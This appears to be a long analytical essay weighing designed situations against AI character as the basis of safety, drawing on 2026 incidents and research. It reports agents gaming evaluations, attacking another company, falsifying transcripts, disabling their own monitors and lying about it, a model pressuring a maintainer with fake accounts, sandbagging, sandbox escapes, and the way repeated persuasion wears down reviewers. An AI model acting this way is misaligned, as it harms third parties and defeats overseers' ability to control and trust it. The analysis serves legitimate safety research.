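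The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually received a task that an unintended flaw in the evaluation made impossible, so they tried to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. They believed the program would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and much of their effort went into defeating that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set one up.

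This was more than an accident, because the agents kept going for days and tried one approach after another. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned work, whereas an agent that had merely misread an instruction would probably have stopped once it realised this. The agents kept the same aim after each obstacle, much as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts.

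But the agents seem to have been aiming for a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigators inferred motives partly from the reasoning the models wrote before acting, which may not reflect their actual motives. Still, the agents' actions are also consistent with trying to pass, since most of their projects would have helped them do so and few would have been much use for anything else.

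We would call this steering by an aim that came from the task, and poor design made the conditions much worse. The impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and the failure of isolation, which Törnberg emphasises, let them cheat together. But the incident is also evidence that an aim that comes from a task may not stay as modest as the task, since these agents attacked another company to try to pass a test, which is a bounded goal.

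It is harder to tell whether a more general aim lay behind the attack. Greenblatt notes OpenAI's statement that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. This suggests that a habit carried over from one setting to another, perhaps a general tendency to seek high scores. The investigation didn't cover the earlier events, so it can't show whether the July agents had learned the habit during those events.

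An internal OpenAI model known for its persistence accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. If OpenAI ran equal numbers of each, this is good evidence that disposition affected how models acted in the same situation. But we don't know the numbers, so we can't tell whether the persistent model was more inclined to join or just more common.

Some evidence also supports the situationists. Many agents arrived to find a group already cheating and assigning jobs. About 58% of the agents that used the message board later joined the attack. Agents may have followed the group's lead, much as people in the smoke experiment did nothing when those around them did nothing. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, so it was possible to resist the group's influence.

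The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of what they had done, and METR found false entries, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts. The original source of the transcripts seems to have stayed secure, since the investigators did not see any agent succeed in altering it. This fits the earlier distinction between features that an agent can change through everyday actions and those it could change only with access it doesn't have.

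The investigation also shows that agents can produce far more work than people can check. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 very long transcripts, so each would have had to read about 72 a day to cover them all. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

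### Agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding work. One suppressed automatic alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitor from a program and then falsely told the user it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

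OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It did not consider the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

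The details somewhat favour the task explanation. Each agent had a job to finish and an instruction it could read as covering the monitor. The second agent, for example, was trying to make a program match a reference version, and the monitor was one of the differences. An agent that wanted to avoid being watched might have done more, such as looking for other monitors, but neither report describes this.

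But both agents had thought about the safeguards, so they didn't remove them out of simple ignorance. The second agent's denial is also hard to explain as obedience. It may have been hiding what it had done, or it may have misreported a long job, as agents sometimes do, and one false statement isn't enough to tell which.

Agents have more chances to make both kinds of error on a long job. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training a model to remember better made it stay aligned for longer. If a fix like that removes the unwanted behaviour, a stable aim probably wasn't causing it. But forgetting can't fully explain the October cases, because both agents had the safeguards in mind when they weakened them.

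Developers could test whether an agent drops safety monitors because of what they do or only because it is careless or overzealous. They could give agents many programs to move, each with a safety monitor and another equally inconvenient component, such as a tool that counts page visits. A merely careless or overzealous agent should drop both about equally often. If an agent dropped the counter 2% of the time and the monitor 10% of the time, we would suspect that it was responding to what the monitor does. Developers could then disconnect the monitor in a way the agent can detect and see whether the difference disappears. OpenAI says that it is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

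Until such results exist, the October cases are best treated as unexplained, though the most likely cause is overzealous pursuit of a task. Even that would not make them harmless, because a missing alert causes the security team just as much trouble when the agent switched it off for an innocent reason. An agent that will remove any safeguard that slows it down can also defeat a designed situation without being opposed to it.

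### Persuading people

The remaining way for an agent to change its situation is to change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were better at changing attitudes than elite competitive debaters. They were also better than 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

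Participants in these experiments talked with someone who was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

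Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes did detect a small effect. The single open conversation changed support by 21 points. The researchers also looked at intermediate cases:

| Persuasion | Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
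| Eight weeks of covert persuasion, whole group | 0.034 |
| The same, for people who received the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| Covert persuasion about social media, with people paid to discuss it | 0.168 |
| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. The chatbot also depended on people to create openings. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site.

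The messages that did arrive were also weak, typically running to 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Subtlety also had drawbacks, as the group was slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

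Neither study shows how well an AI agent could persuade a trained overseer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the experts were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade had no training in resisting persuasion. Velez and colleagues studied registered voters' opinions on a policy. An overseer should be harder to persuade, because they decide whether to allow a particular action, can often check the facts, and may have to answer for a mistake.

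Other features of the job should make persuasion easier. A chatbot has to wait for someone to mention the economy, but an overseer has to read every request an agent sends. The agent also doesn't have to hide that it is making a case, because its work includes explaining why it needs permission. In these ways an approval request resembles the open conversation more than the covert one, though it is usually shorter.

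An agent can also ask repeatedly, and it may need only one approval. Suppose a reviewer grants 1% of improper requests. Over 100 requests, the chance of at least one approval is 63%. If persuasion raised the rate by one point, to 2%, that chance would be 87%. If it raised the rate by 21 points, to 22%, the chance would be slightly better than even after only three requests. These calculations treat the decisions as independent, and the effect sizes come from opinions about basic income, so they show only that a small average effect could still matter.

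Both studies also instructed the AI to persuade, so they measure its ability but don't show whether an agent would use that ability on an overseer without being told to. One agent did so in a UK AI Security Institute test, when it put pressure on a software maintainer. In the July incident, agents spent far more effort on the scoring program than on any person, perhaps because the program decided whether they passed. If a human reviewer had been marking their work, the aim of passing would have given them a reason to influence the reviewer.

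A more direct experiment would use professional reviewers and a mix of proper and improper requests. Some reviewers would see only a plain record of what the agent proposed to do, while others would also see the agent's explanation and could question it. If the second group granted more of the improper requests, the difference would measure how much the agent's explanations weaken review. To test whether agents try to persuade reviewers unprompted, researchers would give them a job that needs approval, with instructions that don't mention persuasion.

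## Whether growing capability favours character over situations

All of these experiments and incidents involved agents that people could still stop. Critics of situationist safety expect designed situations to work less well with each new generation of models, until developers have only the agent's character to rely on. Even if they are right, character may not be dependable either, because it would have to hold up in settings where nobody has tested it.

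### Four things that can change

People who say that agents are becoming "more capable" may have any of these in mind:

- Absolute ability is what an agent can do if it tries, such as finding a flaw in a program that every earlier reader missed.
- Relative ability is how this compares with what its designers and overseers can do, using the tools they have.
- Permissions are what people let it do, such as using the internet or spending money.
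- Motive is what it would use its abilities and permissions for.

Permissions and motive aren't abilities, but they often change when abilities do. A company that buys a better coding agent usually lets it into more of its systems. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary of METR's study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly distinguishes means, motive and opportunity.

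Whether an agent can defeat a control depends on its relative ability at a few things, such as finding flaws in software, hiding its actions and persuading people. Absolute ability isn't enough on its own, since a chess program that beats every human player is no harder to switch off than a bad one. In the earlier arithmetic, relative ability and permissions largely determine c, the share of an agent's situations that it sets itself, while motive largely determines q, the chance that it picks an unsupervised situation.

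The strong conclusion, that designed situations fail and safety has to rest on character, holds only if agents keep becoming more capable relative to their designers' tools and also have bad motives. If the tools improve as fast as the agents do, controls should hold about as well as they do now. If the agents outpace the tools but don't want to get around their controls, weak controls may lead to little harm apart from accidents.

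Designed situations fail against a very able agent with bad motives, but so does relying on that agent's character, so this case gives little support to the conclusion that growing capability favours character over situations. Critics can answer that developers should focus on giving agents good motives. That's reasonable, but it needs evidence that developers can instil good motives more reliably than they can build controls.

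### Whether designers keep up

Designers can use capable models too, so better models don't automatically raise an agent's relative ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a containment system has 100 flaws. Designers fix each one with probability r before the agent starts work, and the agent finds each remaining flaw with probability a. Then

chance that the agent finds at least one = 1 − (1 − (1 − r) × a)¹⁰⁰.

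| Agent's chance of finding a flaw (a) | Designers' chance of fixing it first (r) | Flaws the agent finds, on average | Chance it finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.1 | 10% |

If the agent becomes five times better at finding flaws while designers go from fixing half of them to fixing 95%, it has half as many left to use. But it may need only one, and its chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw has hardly fallen. Designers have to fix nearly every flaw before the agent is likely to find none it can use.

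The two searches are unrelated in the model. This is too pessimistic if designers search with copies of the same agent, because the copies will tend to find the flaws that matter, which are the ones the agent would have found.

OpenAI describes trying something like this in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026. The company moved the training of its most capable models offline and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers sealed off from the real one), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Critics can point out that the models got through barriers built to hold them, while defenders can point out that OpenAI learned this from its own test and strengthened its defences before resuming training.

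OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes further layers of protection. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This cutoff would have made a large difference in July, when the agents kept going for days, but only if somebody had noticed them and given the order. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools, because the July incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

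Using AI to test containment depends on the testing model doing its best. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger of "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. If the testing model shares the motives of the contained model, designers could wrongly believe that they are keeping up. They could plant known flaws, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing to test human reviewers, but a clever tester might report those and keep quiet about others. So at high levels of capability, designed situations depend on the dispositions of at least some AI systems, though these could be different systems from the agent under control, with narrower jobs.

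OpenAI would like each training run to have a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### Why the risk was low in July

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and some examples withheld from the public version led them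 to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

Their reasoning weakens the case for designed situations, because it relies on limited capability, the one source of safety that everyone expects to disappear. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure, so developers may not notice when this protection has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's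 early warning threshold.

The review is no more favourable to character. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't give alignment training the main credit either, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review is not a reason to give up on controls and trust the models.

Anthropic considers severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive, meaning present in all sorts of contexts, to be very unlikely. It rates its safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophe from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive. So Anthropic relies more on controls to guard against something like Doris's local traits, and more on the model's overall disposition to guard against a broadly bad character. That division seems sensible, but it means the controls are weakest against the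 most complete failures of character.

### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) more or less accidentally compared how different models behave with the same permissions. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5. That is 21% of its runs, compared with one of the 79 runs by the other models.

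The models had similar permissions, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves, though it could reflect ability as well as motive. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but failed.

The situation mattered too. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard. Effective isolation would have protected the people targeted in all ten runs, whatever the models' characters.

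In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated too. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in other developers' models.

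Situationists usually show that trivial things change conduct, but here conduct stayed the same despite a difference that should have mattered a great deal. The tendency to press on with the task was apparently quite robust, so a stable disposition isn't always one a developer would want. It's also possible that Mythos 5 didn't believe what it was told. Testers do make things up, and a model that had learned to discount such statements might attack at the same rate even if it cared about real victims, and so could still harm them.

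Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, which is the best evidence from this case that dispositions can improve as capability grows. But they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

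The two explanations can produce the same figures. Suppose a model attacks 20% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 2% of the time when it believes it is a test. If it suspects a test in half of its runs, it attacks in 11% of them. An otherwise identical successor that suspects a test in 90% of its runs attacks in 3.8%. The attack rate has fallen by about two thirds, but the successor is just as dangerous when it believes a situation is real.

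Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea that nothing was real as an excuse to attack. Researchers could limit comparisons to runs where the models don't mention testing, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. In its account of the replay, AISI (2026) holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

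### How far trained dispositions carry over

Relying on character requires training that works beyond the cases developers trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that this sometimes happens. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits.

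That last result resembles a local trait, and a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model had learned something broader. Material about reasons carried over further, which fits the everyday idea that people apply a rule better in new cases when they understand why it exists.

The problem hasn't gone away. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing from inside a company that relies heavily on character training and has every reason to hope it works.

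Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that answers to questionnaires predict an agent's conduct, and they think current alignment training has a structurally identical problem. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of office messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy and gossip about a rival's research, along with a cheerful email about the company's switch to a new version tomorrow. Nothing marks the email as the start of a moral dilemma. A model that has learned to behave well mainly when somebody spells out the ethical question may not notice this one.

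Language models are also sensitive to irrelevant details, much as people seem to have been in the dime study. For *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and pictures with no bearing on any moral question, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers put one before each of a large set of moral questions and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

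On easy questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts cut the probability that one small Llama model would choose the moral action by about 30 percentage points on average. But most of that drop came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the models. The emotional content had a much clearer effect when a small Gemma model judged other people's everyday actions. After unpleasant texts, the probability that it would call an action wrong was 48 points higher than with no text and 53 points higher than with neutral ones. On longer stories from an online forum, answers shifted in no consistent direction.

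Three of the four models in the text experiments were very small, and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the study provides little evidence about the most capable agents. It is also a questionnaire, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism applies to it too. An agent that reads irrelevant text all day might be more or less steady than a model that gets one odd paragraph before a question. We would like to see the experiment repeated with agents that have real tasks and find the distractors in their email.

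Some evidence suggests that a model can have broader dispositions. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for patterns of internal activity that go with personality traits in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each of five traits, they had a language model write 500 pairs of descriptions of people reacting to the same situation in opposite ways. The pattern they picked for conscientiousness was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others, and rewording the descriptions made little difference. Strengthening or weakening patterns like this one shifted the model's advice in the matching direction across a separate, varied set of situations.

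So something inside the model behaves a bit like a broad trait, and a developer could perhaps adjust it. Zhang and colleagues showed that an outside intervention can push conduct the same way across many situations, but they didn't show that a model left alone would behave consistently. The interventions also improved some results on tests of social ability and worsened others, so a developer who strengthened one trait might get others they hadn't intended.

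Wang and colleagues' results suggest that dispositions become more stable as models improve. If so, good training will bring more benefit and bad training will be harder to undo.

### Choosing what will shape you

Even if a developer gives an agent a good character, that character has to last. The objection to designed situations also applies to relying on character, because an agent that picks its own situations also picks much of what will shape its later dispositions.

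Personality psychologists have found this in people. In 2003 Brent Roberts, Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt used data on young New Zealanders followed from the age of 18 to 26. They found that the traits that led people into particular kinds of work tended to be the same traits that changed in response to that work, and they called these relations "corresponsive". Someone who takes a demanding job partly because she is ambitious may become more ambitious by doing it. Emmons and colleagues said that traits affect both how people choose situations and how they respond to them. The New Zealand findings add a third step, in which the response changes the trait.

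AI agents could go through a similar loop in several ways. An agent that cuts a corner early in a long job does the rest of the job with a record that makes cutting corners look normal. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the situations its own actions lead to, so it gets no practice at asking for help if it never asks. Models may also influence their successors by writing training data or helping to design the training.

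A toy calculation shows how a small difference could grow. Suppose an agent picks quick, careless jobs 55% of the time and careful ones otherwise. Each quick job raises its tendency to pick quick jobs by 5 percentage points, and each careful job lowers it by 5. If its developer assigns equal numbers of each, the tendency ends at 55%. If the agent chooses for itself, the tendency rises to about 63% on average after ten jobs. Under the same rules, a copy that starts at 45% and also chooses for itself falls to about 37%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 26.

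The copy that started out slightly more careful has become even more careful, so freedom to choose doesn't always damage character. Believers in character can fairly reply that a good enough agent would, like Ulysses, seek out situations that keep it good. But developers would need to know which kind of agent they had before giving it that freedom, and they have no dependable way to find out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

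The loop is also easier to break in AI systems than in people. A typical model's weights stay the same while it works, so what it does today can change its lasting dispositions only if developers later train on it. Unlike an employer, a developer can leave the record of a bad week out of training, clear the agent's notes, or restore last month's copy. But these are all ways of controlling the agent's situation, and they work only while the agent can't interfere with its own training. A developer who relies on character instead of designed situations still depends on the situations in which that character forms.

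Character has also had the least time to form during training. OpenAI points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. A company can hardly rely on character it hasn't yet instilled, so safety at that stage has to depend mostly on containment, even for people who expect it to depend mostly on character later.

### The case for working on character anyway

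The best reason to care about an AI system's character may be that the people who control it could misuse it, rather than that it could escape control. In *The importance of AI character*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) imagine a general who is planning a coup and tells the AI managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone. Monitoring, approvals and an off-switch don't help if the general controls them, and they may make things worse by ensuring that the AI obeys him. An AI that refused would provide a safeguard that the general's own oversight could not.

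They also point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't pass it on, although protocol required him to. Designers can prepare only for situations they have thought of, but an agent keeps its dispositions in situations they didn't foresee. If AI systems end up advising leaders and running organisations, some of them will face decisions that no rule covers.

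MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise the main counterargument, that other forces will leave character little room to matter. Competition for customers and military advantage may push companies towards AI systems that do whatever users want, or that let users pick the AI's character. People's instructions will also limit how an AI can express its character. A user who wants to do something unethical can ignore the AI's objections, retrain it, or divide the task into parts that each look harmless. This is close to a situationist argument about companies and users, in which their circumstances determine how AI systems behave, whatever anyone intended.

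MacAskill and Davidson answer that these constraints are real but loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably, and only a few companies may be leading when it matters most. People often don't know exactly what they want from an AI, which leaves it some discretion. Early choices may also influence public expectations, and so what companies build later.

Their most interesting answer is that a company could train an AI to behave well in a constitutional crisis at almost no commercial cost, because such crises hardly ever happen and customers don't choose an AI for how it would behave in one. That seems right about the cost, but because crises are so rare, ordinary use will never show whether the training worked. An AI's good answers about a hypothetical coup would be weak evidence that it had, since Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and still carry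 it out. Developers would have to build realistic crises to test the AI in, and a capable model might recognise them as tests.

MacAskill and Davidson use "character" more broadly than most critics of situationist safety do. They include the developer's instructions to a model and any filters on its output, which are parts of the model's situation under the definition used so far. Some of the character work they recommend is therefore situation design.

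They also suggest aiming for characters that would be safe even if training only partly succeeded. A developer could try to instil myopia, honesty and deference to humans, so that a failure in one wouldn't be catastrophic. But the same developer would instil all three in one model, probably by similar methods, so they could fail together.

They also suggest making AI systems highly risk-averse, so that the systems might cooperate even if their goals were wrong. This disposition is narrow and easier to test than general goodness, because researchers can offer the agent real choices between safe and risky options. But it protects people only if somebody offers the agent a sure reward for cooperating and keeps misconduct risky. An agent that became sure of getting away with a theft would see no risk in it, so risk aversion would give it no reason to hold back.
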